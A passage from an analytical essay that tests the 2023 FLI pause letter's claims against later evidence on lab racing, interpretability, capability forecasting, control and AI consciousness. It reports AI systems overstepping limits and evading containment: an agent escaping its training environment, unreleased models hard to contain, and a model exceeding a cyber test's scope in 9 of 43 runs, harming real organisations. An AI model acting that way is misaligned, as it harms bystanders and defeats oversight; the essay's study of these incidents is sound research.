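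Agreement with the text was a much less common motive. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but he valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, was more typical. He said you obviously don't agree with everything in a document like this, so you sign if you agree on average.

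Every signatory who took part thought companies were developing AI too fast, and many connected this with how poorly anyone understood the models. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT, said the models were so uninterpretable that "we have often no idea what they're doing". Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist based in Sweden, said people were building systems too complex to understand and control, and might use them anyway where lives were at stake. Winfield considered this simply bad engineering. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well), made a similar complaint, noting that civil engineers with a new way to build a bridge don't just put one up and let the public try it.

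These views come close to two of the sentence's claims, that the labs are racing and that nobody properly understands what they are making. Struckman and Kupiec's questionnaires didn't ask about the claim that these systems are minds, and some of what signatories volunteered goes against it. Samuel Tenka, a signatory and doctoral student at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, said current AI was nowhere near human cognition, but that in many jobs it only had to be good enough. Rojas, another signatory, thought it unnecessary and even dangerous to give AI systems a human-like quality, and objected to products that presented ChatGPT as a "coach".

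The sample is small and self-selected, so the respondents may have been unusually keen on the letter or unusually keen to explain their reservations. They also came from the early, mostly expert part of the list, which makes them a poor guide to the tens of thousands who signed later. We therefore can't assume that signatories in general shared their unanimous worry about speed. These limits matter much less to the question of whether signing meant agreeing with the letter, because Vardi's example is enough to prove that someone could sign it and reject nearly everything in it. The signatures are evidence that many experts wanted AI development to slow down, but very weak evidence that those experts thought GPT-4 was a mind.

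### From digital minds to AI tools

In March 2026 FLI announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles from a coalition of religious groups, trade unions, campaigners and AI researchers. Hardin (2026) reports in FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, that the coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Bengio and Russell endorsed the declaration.

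The preamble begins with companies that "race to develop and deploy AI systems". FLI used the same verbs in 2023, but with "ever more powerful digital minds" in place of "AI systems". The coalition wants "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" instead. One principle is that AI should identify itself as nonhuman and shouldn't claim experiences it lacks. Another rules out legal personhood for AI, meaning the ability to hold legal rights and obligations, and adds that AI systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood".

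That last clause implies that somebody could design an AI that deserved personhood. It fits the 2023 sentence if "digital minds" meant capable information-processing systems, since a lab can build those without building anything that deserves rights. It fits poorly if the phrase meant conscious beings, because FLI would then have said in 2023 that labs were already deploying such beings, and three years later backed a declaration that treats them as something to avoid and includes nothing about what people owe to any that exist. This assumes that consciousness is enough to deserve personhood, which the coalition left open. The declaration therefore supports the modest reading, though a coalition's text from 2026 is only weak evidence of what FLI's staff meant in 2023.

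A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, interprets the clause as a call not to build sentient AI. The pause letter had used "digital minds" for systems already on the market, so the post's title implies that FLI opposes creating things it had said already exist. The post also points out that sentience might emerge unintentionally from current or future designs, in which case a rule about design would not prevent it.

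FLI has since set out its own case against personhood. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) argues that companies could let an AI "person" make risky decisions and then take the blame for them. It adds that software can be copied overnight, so a right to vote or speak freely could give one set of interests millions of voices. Shulman and Bostrom had also started from the ease of copying, but they asked how people might share the world fairly with the copies, whereas Brakel sees it as a reason to refuse them rights. He leaves open whether AI could ever be sentient, and his objections about blame and copying would apply even if it were. FLI's 2023 warning and its position on personhood both depend on what AI systems might do, not on what they might feel.

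FLI's vocabulary, however, has moved closer to that of its critics. Brakel wants AI systems to keep counting as tools so that the companies behind them stay accountable, which is close to Gebru and Mitchell's 2022 argument against calling software sentient. Another FLI paper, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, 2026), calls for the most powerful models to come under the same liability rules as cars, medicines and power tools.

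## How each claim stands against the evidence

### Racing, and being able to stop

Hardly anyone in 2023 denied that the labs were racing. Bender agreed that they were, and the companies advertised it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today" when the company launched a version of its search engine Bing built on ChatGPT's technology. Struckman and Kupiec recount that Google's management declared a "Code Red", shifted the company towards AI projects and set up a fast-track review to release products sooner.

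The main disagreement is about "out-of-control", which could mean that the companies can't stop or only that they won't. People who rejected the pause often gave reasons that support the first reading. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling it "sort of a collective action problem". Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China instead. Both described a race that no single participant could end, which is roughly what FLI had written.

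Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, told the same conference audience in France that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause and had wanted to ask for it "for the record". Less than a month later, in July 2023, he announced his own AI company, xAI, which he had incorporated in March. This may have been hypocrisy, but it is also what one would expect if Tegmark's account of the race is right.

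By late 2026 the companies were discussing possible limits on AI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published the company's scores. He admitted, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

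Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's figures in return and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still had doubts about using perplexity as the basis for a limit. Labs measure it before the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Labs could also game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

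Companies that can do this are not helpless. OpenAI has even paused alone, which Tegmark had said no company could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. But OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

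Nothing Altman and Brockman have proposed so far would end the race. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Anthropic has partly answered the question of who would check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to embed outside evaluators who can verify its safety practices and report incidents. But that covers only one company, and Hinton's point about China would apply even if every American lab signed up. Altman and Brockman also wrote that competition "drives progress", so they may want to slow the race more than they want to end it.

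This evidence fits a race that the participants could end together but haven't. "Out-of-control" describes that fairly, provided nobody uses it to excuse any one company. The test would be whether a lab that reaches an agreed limit with a rival close behind stops and lets outsiders confirm it.

### What researchers understand

OpenAI knew GPT-4's training data and design, and could have ended the secrecy Bender objected to by publishing them. FLI's phrase "not even their creators" must therefore refer to a different kind of ignorance.

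Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (October 2023) that researchers know a network's mathematics exactly, because each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but don't know why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see. Studies from the same year strongly support FLI on this point. When Anthropic examined a small one-layer model, the person rating its neurons couldn't form any hypothesis about what the median neuron did. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

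Both figures come from Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field had been too pessimistic. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had shared the usual explanation for the poor results, called superposition. On this view, a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts, such as a well-known one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second network instead.

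Cammarata now thinks most neurons can be understood as they are. In an open model called Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are unexplained. Many neurons that look muddled took on new jobs by association. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and says the percentages depend on what you count as one thing.

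Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached compatible results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron adds the word "John" for two inputs with almost nothing in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

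Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the neurons a model used to name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found that small groups of neurons handled the middle step, from city to state, and that altering those neurons changed the answer. This is some evidence against Bender's suggestion that there may be no hidden reasoning to explain.

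Knowing what each part of a model does is still far from explaining how the whole works. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that switching off about 92% of the neurons in the parts of a model they tested raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 for each token (a word or part of a word), and the largest about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear one-line label, a full account of how the largest model produced one token would take about 286,000 lines.

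No one outside Goodfire has yet tested the 90% figure, although inneratom-ai plans to. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of the work to transfer to the leading labs' own models but notes that outsiders can't tell how much, because the designs are secret. The secrecy Bender criticizes therefore worsens the lack of understanding that FLI warns about.

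The research has practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. It also found that most of the methods it examined for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead, so someone who read only the model's answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

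The letter's claim that "no one can understand" these digital minds was close to literally true in 2023, but it is now too strong because researchers understand many of the pieces. It would be plainly false if someone could inspect a leading model's internals and predict how it would act in situations nobody had tried.

### Trends and single answers

OpenAI had refuted the strictest reading of "no one can predict" before FLI published the letter. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes how OpenAI forecast the model's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the loss of small models is a good guide to that of large ones.

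A model's particular abilities are harder to forecast than its loss. On a multiple-choice question, loss depends only on how much probability the model gives the right answer. The model's score also depends on whether it gives any wrong answer a higher probability, so a small shift among the wrong answers can turn a pass into a fail. Reinforcement learning also changes the model after pretraining, which is the stage that loss measures.

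Overall progress can also depart from its trend. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. A separate benchmark, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

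The index's earlier trend, extended from April 2024, predicts only about half the progress that followed. The acceleration roughly coincided with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, which made individual models harder to forecast from their loss and may also have broken the general trend.

A good forecast of a model's average ability isn't enough to predict whether its next answer will be right. A model that scores 95% on a test still gets one question in twenty wrong, and you can't tell from the score which one.

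FLI and its critics were worried about different failures of prediction. FLI feared abilities that nobody had foreseen. Anthropic still takes that seriously, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Narayanan and Kapoor were more concerned about people, such as CNET's readers, who rely on wrong answers. FLI's concern would be easier to judge if labs published forecasts of specific abilities before training each model, so that others could score the forecasts afterwards.

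### Withholding a model and controlling it

The first weeks of the new Bing show the limits of Bender's reply that companies control their systems by deciding whether to release them. In February 2023 its chatbot produced messages declaring love for the Times reporter Kevin Roose and urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft had chosen to launch the product and soon limited the length of conversations, but it had not known that long conversations would lead to such messages.

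Withholding a model offers less protection now that models act as agents on their makers' own computers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Mills also attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

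The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The sources also disagreed about what to do. Some believed the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Better-documented evidence comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the proportion is a poor guide to ordinary use. The result still fits FLI's wording, because staying within bounds in only 34 of 43 runs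 is not reliable.

Outside reviewers are less worried about the immediate danger. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their makers intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own account.

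METR had much more access for a second review, in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the risk is low mainly because models are limited, there is less reason for confidence as they become more capable.

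OpenAI's leaders now connect understanding with control much as FLI did. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if its makers aligned it perfectly. Their warning concerns future systems, while FLI's also covered products already on sale.

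A few years without a disaster wouldn't prove FLI wrong, because weak models and well-controlled models would both produce that record. A more informative test is to plant a dangerous tendency in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons help with this kind of task, though in small-scale research on open models.

### Which kind of mind

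If a digital mind is a capable information-processing system, the claim was true in 2023 and is beyond dispute now. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that exam scores are weak evidence of real usefulness doesn't apply to such a result.

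The claim that these systems think as humans do is much weaker. The middle step from city to state looks a little like human reasoning, but other steps don't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

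The capability of these systems is a poor guide to whether any of them is conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew a list of 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. According to one theory, a conscious system has a "global workspace", which makes information available to many specialised parts at once. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. They assumed that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body can accept all their findings about the indicators and still reject the conclusion that such a machine would be conscious.

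Experiments on introspection are more direct, but they too are about function. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey identified patterns of activity inside a model that represent specific concepts. He then inserted one of these patterns while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It sometimes did so before the concept had affected its written output, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own text.

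That is evidence that a model can sometimes report on its own internal state, which many people would have doubted in 2023. But as Lindsey himself stressed, it isn't evidence that being in that state feels like anything. A car's fuel gauge also reports an internal state. What a chatbot writes about its feelings is even less useful, because the chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their own.

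FLI never claimed that GPT-4 was conscious, so its dispute with Bender isn't over an experimental result. More tests of language models won't be enough to determine whether GPT-4 was conscious while theorists disagree about which functions, if any, produce experience. Researchers would first need a theory that had been tested successfully on people and animals.
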